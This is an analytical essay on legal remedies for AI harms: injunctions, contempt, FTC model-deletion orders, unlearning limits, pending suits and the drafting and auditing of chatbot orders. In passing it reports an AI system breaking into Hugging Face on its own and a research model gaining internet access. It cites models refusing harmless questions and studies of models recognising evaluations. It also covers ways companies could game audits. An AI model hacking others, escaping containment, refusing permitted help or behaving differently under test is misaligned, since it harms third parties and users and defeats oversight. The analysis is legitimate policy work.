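The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products could not use the Amazon store. Browsers normally identify themselves to websites with a short text called a user-agent string. Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

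On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney barred Perplexity from using AI agents to enter the protected parts of Amazon's site or to create accounts there. She also ordered the company to destroy the Amazon data it had obtained and certify its compliance (eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*). Perplexity would have had to withdraw its Comet assistant from one website, but Comet would have worked as before everywhere else.

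The order never took effect. The Ninth Circuit paused it the following week (Bloomberg's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026) and threw it out on August 4. The court thought Amazon was unlikely to win because the user, not Perplexity, enters Amazon's site with the help of Perplexity's tool (Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*).

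Anthropic similarly argues that Claude's users are responsible for copying lyrics. The Perplexity ruling does not decide the lyrics case because it interprets a different statute. But a developer who can show that the user performed the forbidden act may avoid an order, even if the developer's software did much of the work.

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, a regulator rather than a court, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored access four weeks later, after adding an age question for Italian users and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. Leaving was quick and gave OpenAI time to negotiate a milder change that let it return.

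### Contempt and Apple's 27% fee

Even a clear order can fail if the company finds a way around it. A plaintiff who suspects this can ask the judge to hold the company in civil contempt, but must prove a breach with clear and convincing evidence. The company can answer that it obeyed, that it could not obey, or that the order left fair room for doubt. A judge who finds a breach can fine the company, make it compensate the plaintiff, and tighten the order. Criminal contempt punishes past disobedience and requires stronger proof.

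Apple's dispute with Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, shows how much an order's wording matters. App developers had to use Apple's payment system, and Apple usually kept 30% of each sale. In September 2021, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers barred Apple from prohibiting buttons or links that lead customers to other ways of paying.

The order took effect in January 2024, and Apple allowed the links but charged 27% on purchases that customers made within seven days of following one. On a $10 sale, a developer would keep $7 through Apple's system but about $6.70 through a link, after Apple took $2.70 and a card company perhaps 60 cents. Apple also restricted how links could look and showed customers a warning screen. By May 2024, only 34 of about 136,000 developers had applied to use links.

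Apple's internal documents showed that it had modelled how much friction would make developers give up on links, according to a case summary by the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group. In April 2025 the judge held Apple in contempt and banned any commission on purchases made through the links. The Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding that December but thought a total ban on commissions resembled a criminal punishment. Apple may charge a fee based on costs "genuinely and reasonably necessary" for handling the links (The Next Web's *Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal over the App Store contempt finding*).

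The Supreme Court agreed in June 2026 to hear Apple's appeal. Apple's *Cert Reply* (2026) stresses that the order never mentioned commissions, which the Ninth Circuit acknowledged. The Ninth Circuit allows contempt for violating the "spirit" of an order, while most federal appeals courts require a breach of its clear words (AEI). Apple's argument has some force, since Rule 65(d) requires orders to use specific terms. But under the stricter rule, Apple's 15 months of obstruction might have gone unpunished.

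The Supreme Court's answer will matter more for AI systems than for most products, because nobody can list every forbidden output beforehand. If a court barred a company's chatbot from printing a song's lyrics, the company could block exact copies but allow a version with every tenth word changed. A judge who enforces the spirit of the order could punish the company for that.

If the Court insists on clear wording, the drafters will have to write the purpose into the text. The lyrics agreement partly does this, since it forbids weakening the guardrails' "efficacy" and lets the publishers complain about derived works as well as copies.

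### How the companies complied

| Case | What the order or deal limited | Method of compliance | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concord and Anthropic | Lyrics in Claude's text | Filter, in place before the order | In force during the lawsuit |
| GEMA and OpenAI | Nine lyrics, in answers and in the model | A filter for answers, but a new model or a licence for the stored copy | On appeal |
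| Offlimits and Grok | Undressing people without consent | Unknown; the order allows a filter or removal of the feature | No published test since the ruling |
| Amazon and Perplexity | The assistant's use of Amazon's site | Leaving one website | Cancelled before it took effect |
| Universal and Udio | Songs leaving the platform | Removing downloads | Replacement service planned for 2026 |

None of these companies is known to have retrained a model because a court ordered it to. Judges may accept filters because filters interfere little with the rest of the product, though a lyrics filter is much harder to check than the removal of Udio's download button.

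A filter also works only while the company runs the model on its own computers. Stability could block prompts on its own service, but it had published Stable Diffusion's weights. Anyone who had downloaded them could run the model without the block. A court could order the developer to retrain the model for its next version, but that would not change the copies already downloaded, and the court could not make everyone who had one delete it.

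## Orders to delete data or models

A deletion order requires a company to destroy data, and sometimes every model it trained on them, whereas a filter on lyrics or images leaves the company with both. The idea comes from disgorgement, an older remedy that makes a wrongdoer give up its profits. If a company trains a face recognition system on photographs it had no right to use, deleting only the photographs has little effect on the company, because the system has already learned from them. The World Privacy Forum, a privacy research group, compares this to letting a company act improperly and keep the gains.

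The FTC has ordered companies to delete data or models more often than any court has. Companies usually pay the agency nothing for a first privacy offence, and in 2021 the Supreme Court held, in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, that the agency could not recover money through its main power to sue in federal court. Destroying a model may therefore be the only part of an FTC order that costs the company much.

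### Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum

In November 2019, the FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that had obtained millions of Facebook profiles, to delete them. The *Final Order* also covered any "algorithms or equations" that came even partly from the profiles. The firm had ten days from the order's effective date to destroy everything and 30 days to confirm this in a sworn statement. Cambridge Analytica was already bankrupt and did not contest the case, so probably no one still planned to sell anything the order covered.

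Cambridge Analytica had promised to delete the data before. Facebook accepted its written assurances after the first news reports in 2015, then heard in 2018 that some of the data had survived. A sworn statement carries more weight because a false one can lead to prosecution, but the FTC still relies on the company's own account.

Everalbum ran Ever, an app for storing photos, and also developed face recognition software for other businesses. According to the FTC's complaint, between 2017 and 2019 it combined millions of faces from users' photos with public datasets to train that software. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, which became final in 2021, required the company to delete:

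- the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts, within 30 days;
- the numerical descriptions of the faces of users who had not consented to them, within 90 days;
- any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric information, within 90 days.

Everalbum had to submit a sworn statement for each deletion. It paid no fine but had to delete its models, while Facebook had paid $5 billion in 2019 and kept its face recognition technology. Commissioner Rohit Chopra criticised the earlier settlements with Facebook and YouTube for letting the companies keep such technology.

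The company's main business survived the order. It had closed the Ever app in 2020, and in September that year it released a new face recognition model that used no Ever data, a representative said in Biometric Update's *FTC declares facial recognition surveillance tech dangerous*. It then renamed itself Paravision, and its 2022 compliance report describes selling face recognition to businesses and governments. The company says it now trains on public datasets, pictures of consenting employees and images from suppliers who must obtain consent. The model it lost to the order was therefore already outdated. In 2019, NBC News had exposed the company's use of Ever photos, and the publicity or the FTC's investigation may have led it to build the replacement.

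### Children's data and Rite Aid's cameras

WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, offered a weight-loss app called Kurbo to children as young as eight. In March 2022, the FTC announced that the company had agreed to pay $1.5 million for collecting their information without parental permission. It also had to delete the data of children whose parents did not consent, destroy any models built with children's data and swear that it had done so. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) notes that the government neither alleged that Kurbo had trained a model on the data nor identified one to destroy. The order let the app continue if parents consented.

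Later orders applied to larger companies but did not affect their main products, which are still sold. In 2023 Ring, Amazon's home camera company, agreed to pay $5.8 million and delete models derived from customers' videos that its staff had unlawfully viewed. In 2024 the antivirus maker Avast agreed to pay $16.5 million and destroy the browsing data it had passed to a subsidiary for sale and algorithms derived from that data.

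The drugstore chain Rite Aid received a deletion order and a ban on using face recognition for surveillance. From 2012 to 2020 it used face recognition in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC, the system produced thousands of false matches, and staff followed, searched and publicly accused innocent customers. False matches were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian areas.

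In December 2023 Rite Aid agreed not to use face recognition for surveillance for five years. It had 45 days to delete the images (HIPAA Journal), and also had to delete any algorithms developed from them and tell its suppliers to do the same. Its chief executive had to certify compliance every year. The company paid no fine (Mayer Brown, *More Than a Ban on Facial Recognition Use*, 2023). A ban on face recognition is much easier to check than the deletion of a model, but Rite Aid had abandoned the system three years earlier and was already in bankruptcy. It closed its last stores in October 2025 (Washington Examiner, *Rite Aid closes all of its stores nationwide*, 2025), so we can't know whether it would have brought the system back when the ban ended.

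### The FTC's retreat

The FTC has since become less willing to order deletion. Its commissioner Mark Meador said in March 2026 that such orders "are viewed as the more extreme measures", though he added that all options remained available (Hughes and Whitford (2026), *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). That day the agency settled with the dating site OkCupid over its handling of users' data, without requiring payment or deletion. Its $10 million settlement with Disney over children's videos had not required deletion either. In June 2026, after a data breach at the school software company Illuminate Education, the FTC did order the company to delete student data it no longer needed (Alston & Bird (2026)), but that case concerned storage and security.

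Clarifai, an AI company, still deleted photos and models after the OkCupid settlement. OkCupid had given it about three million user photos in 2014, and Clarifai trained face recognition models on them. In April 2026 Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted both the photos and the models, although the agency had not accused it of wrongdoing (The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026)). A member of Congress was also asking questions. By then, Clarifai had held the photos for almost 12 years, and models from that period were probably worth very little.

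### The pirated books in *Bartz v. Anthropic*

The largest deletion tied to a generative AI company did not include its models. Authors sued Anthropic in 2024 for using their books to train Claude. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that the training was fair use, which needs no licence, but that downloading millions of pirated books to keep in a permanent library was not.

That September, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 482,000 books. It also agreed to destroy the files it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, and the copies it had made from them, within 30 days of final judgment. It did not have to delete or retrain any model, and it said it had not used the pirated files to build any model it had released. The judge had found fault with how Anthropic got the books but not with the training, so the authors had little legal basis for demanding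 that it delete the models.

Anthropic had just announced annualized revenue of more than $5 billion, so the settlement equalled less than four months of revenue. Facebook's $5 billion penalty was smaller relative to its revenue, at about one month's worth. But Claude stayed the same, so the settlement did not cause a design change.

The Bartz v. Anthropic settlement may have changed how AI companies obtain books. Even if a company saw only a one-in-five chance of having to pay $3,000 for a pirated book, its expected cost would be $600, far more than the price of most books. Buying and scanning books is cheaper, and Judge William Alsup had ruled it lawful.

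### Clearview AI's customers and its new part-owners

Clearview AI copied billions of photos from the internet and sells police a tool that searches them by face. It settled two Illinois lawsuits, and neither settlement required it to delete its database.

In 2022 the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, obtained a settlement that limits who Clearview can sell to. The company may not sell access to its face database to most private businesses anywhere in the United States, and it could not sell to any Illinois government body, including the police, for five years. This is a design change because it alters who can use the product. But the settlement does not restrict sales to Clearview's most important customers, federal agencies and police outside Illinois. US immigration enforcement was still spending money on Clearview in July 2026, according to Cushing and Masnick of the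 technology blog Techdirt.

In a separate class action, Clearview could not afford to pay the people whose faces it had collected. A judge approved a settlement in March 2025 that gives them a 23% stake in the company's value, estimated at $51.75 million. They are paid if Clearview is sold or goes public, or they can choose a share of its revenue for a limited period instead. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected, partly because the deal did not restrict Clearview's conduct. The settlement also gives class members a financial interest in Clearview selling more searches of their faces, because their stake rises with the company's value.

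European regulators have ordered data to be deleted, with little effect. France told Clearview to delete the data of people in France and fined it €20 million in 2022. The next year, France fined it another €5.2 million because it had not shown that it had complied. Clearview says European privacy law does not apply to it because it has no business there.

### Why a model cannot simply forget

A company can delete one customer's record from a database without affecting the rest, but a trained model has no separate records to delete. During training, software processes examples in batches and slightly adjusts the model's weights, often billions of them, after each batch. Each adjustment depends on all the earlier ones, so to remove the effect of one photo exactly, an engineer would need to know how every later step would have gone without it.

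The only sure way to find out is to retrain the model without the photo, which can cost many millions of dollars for a large model. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2019) proposes a cheaper method. The company divides its data into, say, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. If one person asks for deletion, the company retrains only one of the 20 models. But if 20 people ask and their data are scattered at random, it will need to retrain about 13. Each model also learns from less data, which usually makes its answers worse.

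Approximate unlearning trains a finished model a little more so that it stops showing what it learned from the unwanted data. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) made a language model seem to forget the Harry Potter books with about one hour of training on a single graphics chip, compared with the 184,000 chip-hours used to train it originally. But in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch and colleagues (2024) found that the altered model answered Harry Potter questions about as well as the original.

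Other measurements point the same way:

- Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to have lost. After a routine step that makes models cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83%.
- Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found that some further training restored 88% of the accuracy models had before unlearning.

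These results suggest that approximate unlearning mostly hides information. Leaving the material out of the training data works better. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) found that models trained without one category of dangerous text resisted attempts to restore that knowledge more than ten times as long as models given other safeguards after training.

The Everalbum order required the company to destroy any model it had built with the data, regardless of how much of it the model retained, so neither approximate unlearning nor an output filter would satisfy the order. An outsider would struggle to catch a company that kept such a model, because tests for whether a particular text was in the training data often do little better than guessing on large language models.

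### Does destroying a model deter?

Supporters argue that deletion orders deter companies better than fines because they destroy something the company needs. Pixel Envy's *In Three Cases, the FTC Has Demanded Deletion of Algorithms* quotes the journalist Kate Kaye, who described algorithms and their data as "core to how many companies operate and generate revenue".

Suppose Perch, the invented chatbot company, can either pay $3 million for lawful training data or take children's conversations without consent. If taking the conversations carries a one-in-five chance of a $1.5 million fine, the expected fine is $300,000, so Perch takes them. If the penalty also included an order to delete a model that costs $20 million to replace, the expected loss would be $4.3 million, and Perch would pay for the lawful data.

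Critics say the remedy can be wildly disproportionate. If 1,000 of Perch's 10 million training conversations came from children without consent, the phrase "in whole or in part" would require deleting the whole model because of 0.01% of its data, and all its users would lose access to the model. The penalty depends on the cost of the model rather than the harm the company did. But a company can reduce this risk by recording where its data came from and saving copies of the model during training, so that it does not have to retrain from scratch.

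A more damaging objection is that AI companies often replace their models within months, while FTC cases take years. If Perch has already retired the model when the order arrives, its expected loss falls back to $300,000. Everalbum and Clarifai both deleted models from earlier periods. The order has more effect if Perch trained its newer models on the same conversations, because the usual wording covers those models too. The wording may not cover a new model trained on the old model's answers. The Cambridge Analytica order covered anything that "originated" even partly from the data, so it would be easier to apply to such a model than the Everalbum order.

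Courts may also refuse to destroy a large model. Cambridge Analytica did not contest its order and the other companies agreed to theirs, so these cases did not settle whether the FTC can force a company that objects to delete its models. Copyright law lets a judge order the destruction of infringing copies but doesn't require it. Judges normally weigh the harm to the defendant and the public first, and destroying a large model could take away a service that millions of people use for work. Judge Lee was unwilling even to restrict Anthropic's future training on lyrics while the lawsuit over them was pending.

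Companies replace models quickly, which could make a narrower order easier to grant. A judge could let a developer keep its current model for a fixed period but require it to leave the unlawful data out of the next one. The developer would be training a new model anyway, so the order would cost it much less than immediate destruction, and users would not lose the service.

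## What pending suits against AI developers ask for

Plaintiffs suing AI developers in American courts are asking for more than the deletion of data. Some want penalties and warnings, while others want a judge to stop companies from building more advanced models. Florida sued in June 2026, and injured users and bereaved families had filed dozens of suits by that autumn. Eight states then sued OpenAI on October 14, four nonprofits sued five AI companies on November 12, and California sued OpenAI on November 16.

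### Who wants what

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states share lawyers and that their complaints contain large identical passages. The attorneys general accuse OpenAI of calling ChatGPT safe while the chatbot reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide.

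The states suing OpenAI differ more in their demands than in their accusations. According to Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026), Iowa wants penalties, refunds and the deletion of all data on Iowans that OpenAI gathered before a ruling. It also wants OpenAI to stop new tests of advanced models until outside reviewers verify its safeguards. Idaho would allow such tests only in secure environments, subject to independent verification. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the demands would restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values. There is no accepted test for such alignment, so the condition could amount to a ban.

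The Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The state wants warnings about ChatGPT's risks and verified parental consent before OpenAI collects data from children under 13. In September it also asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*, 2026).

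The California Attorney General's *Complaint* accuses OpenAI of "unsafe experiments" that it failed to secure and monitor. In July, one of OpenAI's systems, acting on its own, broke into another AI company, Hugging Face.

Users and families mostly seek damages and a court order to protect other people. Michael Lines, who says he nearly died because of ChatGPT, wants OpenAI to adopt "reasonable safeguards" (*Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026)). Allan Brooks, a Canadian user, wants them "across all AI products" (*A.Brooks AMENDED OpenAI Complaint* (2025)).

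| Kind of remedy | What the plaintiffs want | Who wants it |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | Penalties per violation of $5,000 (Idaho), up to $10,000 (Florida), up to $40,000 (Iowa) and $50,000 (Nebraska); refunds; damages | States, users and families |
| Disclosures | Warnings about risks; notices about children's data; reports of AI systems that exceed their controls | Florida, Idaho |
| Product features | Age checks, parental consent, parental controls | Florida, Iowa, Nebraska |
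| Model behaviour | "Reasonable safeguards" against harmful conversations | Users and families |
| Testing duties | Secure test environments; outside verification before new tests | Idaho, Iowa |
| Bans | No new advanced models, or none without outside oversight | The nonprofits, Florida |

The penalties could be very large, depending on how a court counts violations. If it counted one violation for each of 100,000 Iowa teenagers, Iowa's maximum penalty would be $4 billion. Like any payment for past conduct, the penalty would change ChatGPT only if OpenAI expected to owe more money for keeping the same design.

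A testing duty counts as a design change if a model that fails the test cannot go on sale. The duty alone does not count, because users get the same chatbot. Compliance with the duty is fairly easy to check, since an inspector can see whether a test computer is connected to the internet.

### OpenAI's answer and the state of the cases

OpenAI responded to the eight states by pointing to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. It admitted that no system is perfect, and said it wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just one company" (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)). That argument serves the company's interests, but it is sound, because teenagers could switch to another chatbot as they switched from Juul to disposable e-cigarettes.

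The government suits are at an early stage, and no court appears to have ruled on the eight states' demands. Florida's September motion was still pending in mid-November. OpenAI paused training its most capable models after Florida filed the motion, but the company's own account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), says the pause also followed an incident in which a research model gained limited internet access. The timing alone doesn't show that the motion caused the pause. OpenAI has since resumed training.

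California's courts have put many of the private suits into one coordinated proceeding, the state's counterpart to multidistrict litigation. Tech Justice Law, the organisation behind about a dozen of the earlier suits, expects the four it filed on October 14 to join them. Meanwhile, nine state courts will consider much the same claims, and each could issue a different order about the same chatbot. OpenAI would then have to follow the strictest combination of those orders everywhere or run different versions in different states. That risk gives OpenAI a reason to seek one settlement with all of them, as Meta did.

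### The request to halt development

In a lawsuit, the nonprofits Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI asked a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The companies had not responded in court by the next day.

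The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs obtain injunctions but not damages. A plaintiff must have lost money or property, and the nonprofits say they diverted resources from other work to deal with threats from AI. The California Supreme Court accepted that kind of loss from an organisation in 2023, in *California Medical Association v. Aetna*, so the nonprofits may well meet this requirement.

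The nonprofits will find it harder to show that the companies are breaking a law. Bot Mutiny lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful, including developing artificial general intelligence and using AI systems to improve AI systems. No statute forbids either of these two, so the nonprofits also argue that the conduct is a public nuisance because it endangers health and interferes with people's use of their computers. That argument fits a system that hacks a stranger's network much better than it fits training an unreleased model.

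The suits also quote the companies' leaders. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about one in four. Such statements show that the companies knew of a danger, but they don't show anything a narrower order could correct.

A judge who wanted to grant the halt would have to define an advanced model. If the definition relied on computing power, companies could train more efficient models just below the threshold. The order would bind only the five defendants, leaving developers in China free to continue. The five could not easily agree to pause on their own, because another lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI unit of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. A court order would avoid that accusation, since each company would be obeying a judge.

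### One demand, drafted three ways

Florida wants the court to forbid the "acts and practices set forth above", meaning those described in its 83-page complaint. Florida's rules require an injunction to describe the forbidden acts without referring to a pleading, so the judge would have to write the terms out. The wording matters most for model behaviour, for example if a court wanted Perch, the invented chatbot company, to stop its chatbot from encouraging suicide.

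The judge could impose a general duty: "Perch shall take reasonable care to prevent its chatbot from encouraging suicide." This is close to what Lines and Brooks want. Perch could comply by retraining the model, adding a filter that detects distress, and having staff review the worst conversations. The duty would cover harmful replies that nobody foresaw. But Perch could also choose the cheapest of those measures, hire an expert to call it reasonable, and argue at a contempt hearing that the order was unclear. A court threw out the FTC's order against LabMD because it was vague in this way.

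Alternatively, the judge could list banned replies: "The chatbot shall not describe a method of suicide, call suicide justified, help write a suicide note, or discourage a user from telling someone about suicidal thoughts." Anyone can compare a transcript with this list, so a judge could punish a breach. Perch would probably comply by adding a filter.

The list would miss a great deal, though. Kristie Carrier, whose daughter Alice died by suicide in July 2025, says that ChatGPT told Alice it would "sit in the darkness" with her (*Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026)). None of the four bans covers those words. Whether they comforted Alice or drew her further from her family depends on the rest of the conversation, so it can't be judged from a list of phrases.

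Perch could also obey the list by refusing to discuss suicide at all. Röttger and colleagues (2023) showed in *XSTest* how crude refusals can be. They asked Meta's Llama 2 model 250 harmless questions that resembled dangerous ones, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program), and it refused 38% outright. For a person in crisis, a refusal may do harm because it might leave them with nobody to talk to. Dazzi and colleagues (2014) reviewed studies of whether asking people about suicide makes them more suicidal, and found no significant increase.

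The judge's last option is to cap the chatbot's failure rate, similar to Meta's targets for housing ads: "No version of the chatbot may encourage suicide in more than one in 1,000 test conversations." An auditor would write the conversations, keep them secret and have clinicians grade the replies.

The auditor needs a large sample. A version that fails once in 1,000 conversations would get through 3,000 without a failure only about 5% of the time, so a clean result is good evidence that the version fails less often than the limit allows. But a version that fails only once in 10,000 would still produce at least one failure in about 26% of such tests. The order should therefore let the auditor run a larger test on the same version before anyone raises contempt.

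Perch could game the failure rate in several ways:

- It could submit ten nearly identical versions that each fail once in 1,000. The chance that at least one gets a clean result is about 40%, so the auditor should count every attempt.
- It could make the chatbot refuse everything, unless the order also limits refusals.
- It could give the auditor's accounts extra protection that ordinary users lack, so the auditor should open accounts anonymously, as a customer would.
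- It could rely on short tests. OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards can weaken in long chats, so the test must include conversations that last for hours, which cost more to run and grade.

The conversations also can't stay secret if the auditor reports a failure, because Perch's lawyers will demand to see them. The auditor will then need new ones.

A judge may also hesitate to sign an order that tolerates any encouragement of suicide. For a chatbot as widely used as ChatGPT, one failure in 1,000 could mean many harmful conversations each week. But no developer could meet a zero-failure requirement without ending all conversations about suicide. Of the three drafts, the one that sets a failure rate, combined with a limit on refusals, gives Perch the best reason to improve its chatbot.

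### From a court order to a training run

If Perch retrains the model to obey the list, its engineers will write thousands of user messages likely to draw out the banned replies. They will train the model to answer those messages acceptably, then test it on new messages of the same kind. The score will probably improve. Perch can truthfully report this to the judge, but the result is only weak evidence of how the model will behave in conversations that don't resemble the list.

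Research at Anthropic gives some evidence for this worry. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) tried several ways to stop older Claude models from misbehaving in a test of fictional dilemmas. Training directly on similar cases improved the score on that test, but not on separate audits of the models' behaviour. Training the models to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked much better. It cut misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though giving advice is a different task from facing the dilemma oneself. Documents explaining how Claude should act, and why, also helped.

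If an order lists specific outputs, the company knows in advance how its chatbot will be tested. The easiest way to pass is to train on similar cases, which is the kind of training that carried over worst to new situations. A company that wanted its chatbot to treat a suicidal user well in unfamiliar situations would put more effort into teaching it the reasons behind the rules, but that effort would not count towards complying with the order.

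The evidence is limited because Kutasov and colleagues studied older models' own misconduct in invented situations, not their conversations with distressed people. Training on listed replies may work well enough for a behaviour as specific as describing a method of suicide. Judges also shouldn't order companies to use the better training method, since it may be out of date within a year and no judge can tell whether a company has applied it sincerely. It would be more practical to keep the list as a minimum and have the auditor test kinds of conversation that aren't on it. The company would then benefit from using whatever training carries over best.

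### New versions and recognised tests

Several families blame GPT-4o, but OpenAI has retired that model, so an order that named only GPT-4o would not restrict anything ChatGPT now offers. The publishers who sued Anthropic over lyrics avoided this problem by making their agreement cover new models and products.

A company can change a chatbot's behaviour without replacing the model, by rewriting the system instructions or adjusting a filter, and it can do this without telling anyone. A court order should require a full test before each new model reaches users, a shorter test after any change to the instructions or filters, and surprise tests of the live product in between. If a version fails, the company can return users to the last version that passed, which is cheaper than any remedy carmakers have for cars they have already sold.

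Tests work less well if the product behaves differently during them. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only while they ran. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model may behave better during tests without anyone at its developer intending it.

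Models can often tell when they are being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave several models a mixture of test transcripts and real ones. The best model scored 0.83 at telling them apart, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1, and people scored 0.92. A scripted teenager who announces a plan in the first message is probably easy to recognise as a test. The auditor could base test conversations on real ones, and could also grade a sample of real conversations after removing names and other identifying details. Grading real conversations would be the better check, but strangers would then read some of the most private things people write.

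### Proposals to change the remedies

The legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey anticipated some of these difficulties in *Remedies for Robots* (2019). They describe a drone that engineers trained to fly towards the centre of a circle. Whenever it left the circle, someone switched it off and carried it back inside. The drone learned that leaving was a quick way to return, so it began flying out. Lemley and Casey argue that court orders could have unintended results in the same way, because a judge writes in ordinary language and a machine follows whatever its training rewarded.

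Chatbots have narrowed that gap since 2019, because Perch could paste the judge's order into its system instructions. A model may still follow an instruction in one conversation but not in the next. Lemley and Casey also discuss shutting a system down, which they call the robot death penalty. A shutdown is easy to verify, but it would take a useful service from millions of people to stop a small share of conversations.

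In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, proposes replacing some lawsuits with inspection. The government would license private bodies to certify AI developers, and developers that chose to take part would gain protection from injury suits over customers' misuse of their models.

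In the redesign condition, this protection cuts p, the chance that a harm leads to a payment, to almost zero for the harms it covers. The certifier's standards would then have to replace the incentive that suits had provided. Private inspectors can write standards before anyone is hurt and update them faster than a court can. But developers who choose their own certifier may prefer a lenient one. Facebook's assessor found the company's privacy controls sufficient in the years when Cambridge Analytica got Facebook's data. Fewer suits would also make fewer internal documents public, and those documents have often been the first sign that a company ignored its own staff.

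The protection would also lead to arguments over what counts as "misuse". OpenAI told the court in the Raine case that Adam had got around its safeguards. A certified developer would surely call that misuse, and the family would answer that the product's makers should have expected a 16-year-old in distress to use it in much that way.

By contrast, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) reports that a draft bill in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and place government evaluators inside AI companies. The bill would raise p for incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face, where the victim had no contract with the developer. Polinsky and Shavell are sceptical of product liability in general, but think it most useful for such victims.

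The bill would do less for families like the Carriers, because a user who is harmed is not a third party. These families would still depend on state law, which the draft leaves in place where it is stronger. Ball's protection and the bill's liability could coexist, because nobody misused the system that broke into Hugging Face.

The SAFE AI Act is only a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. By then, OpenAI will probably have replaced every model described in the current suits.
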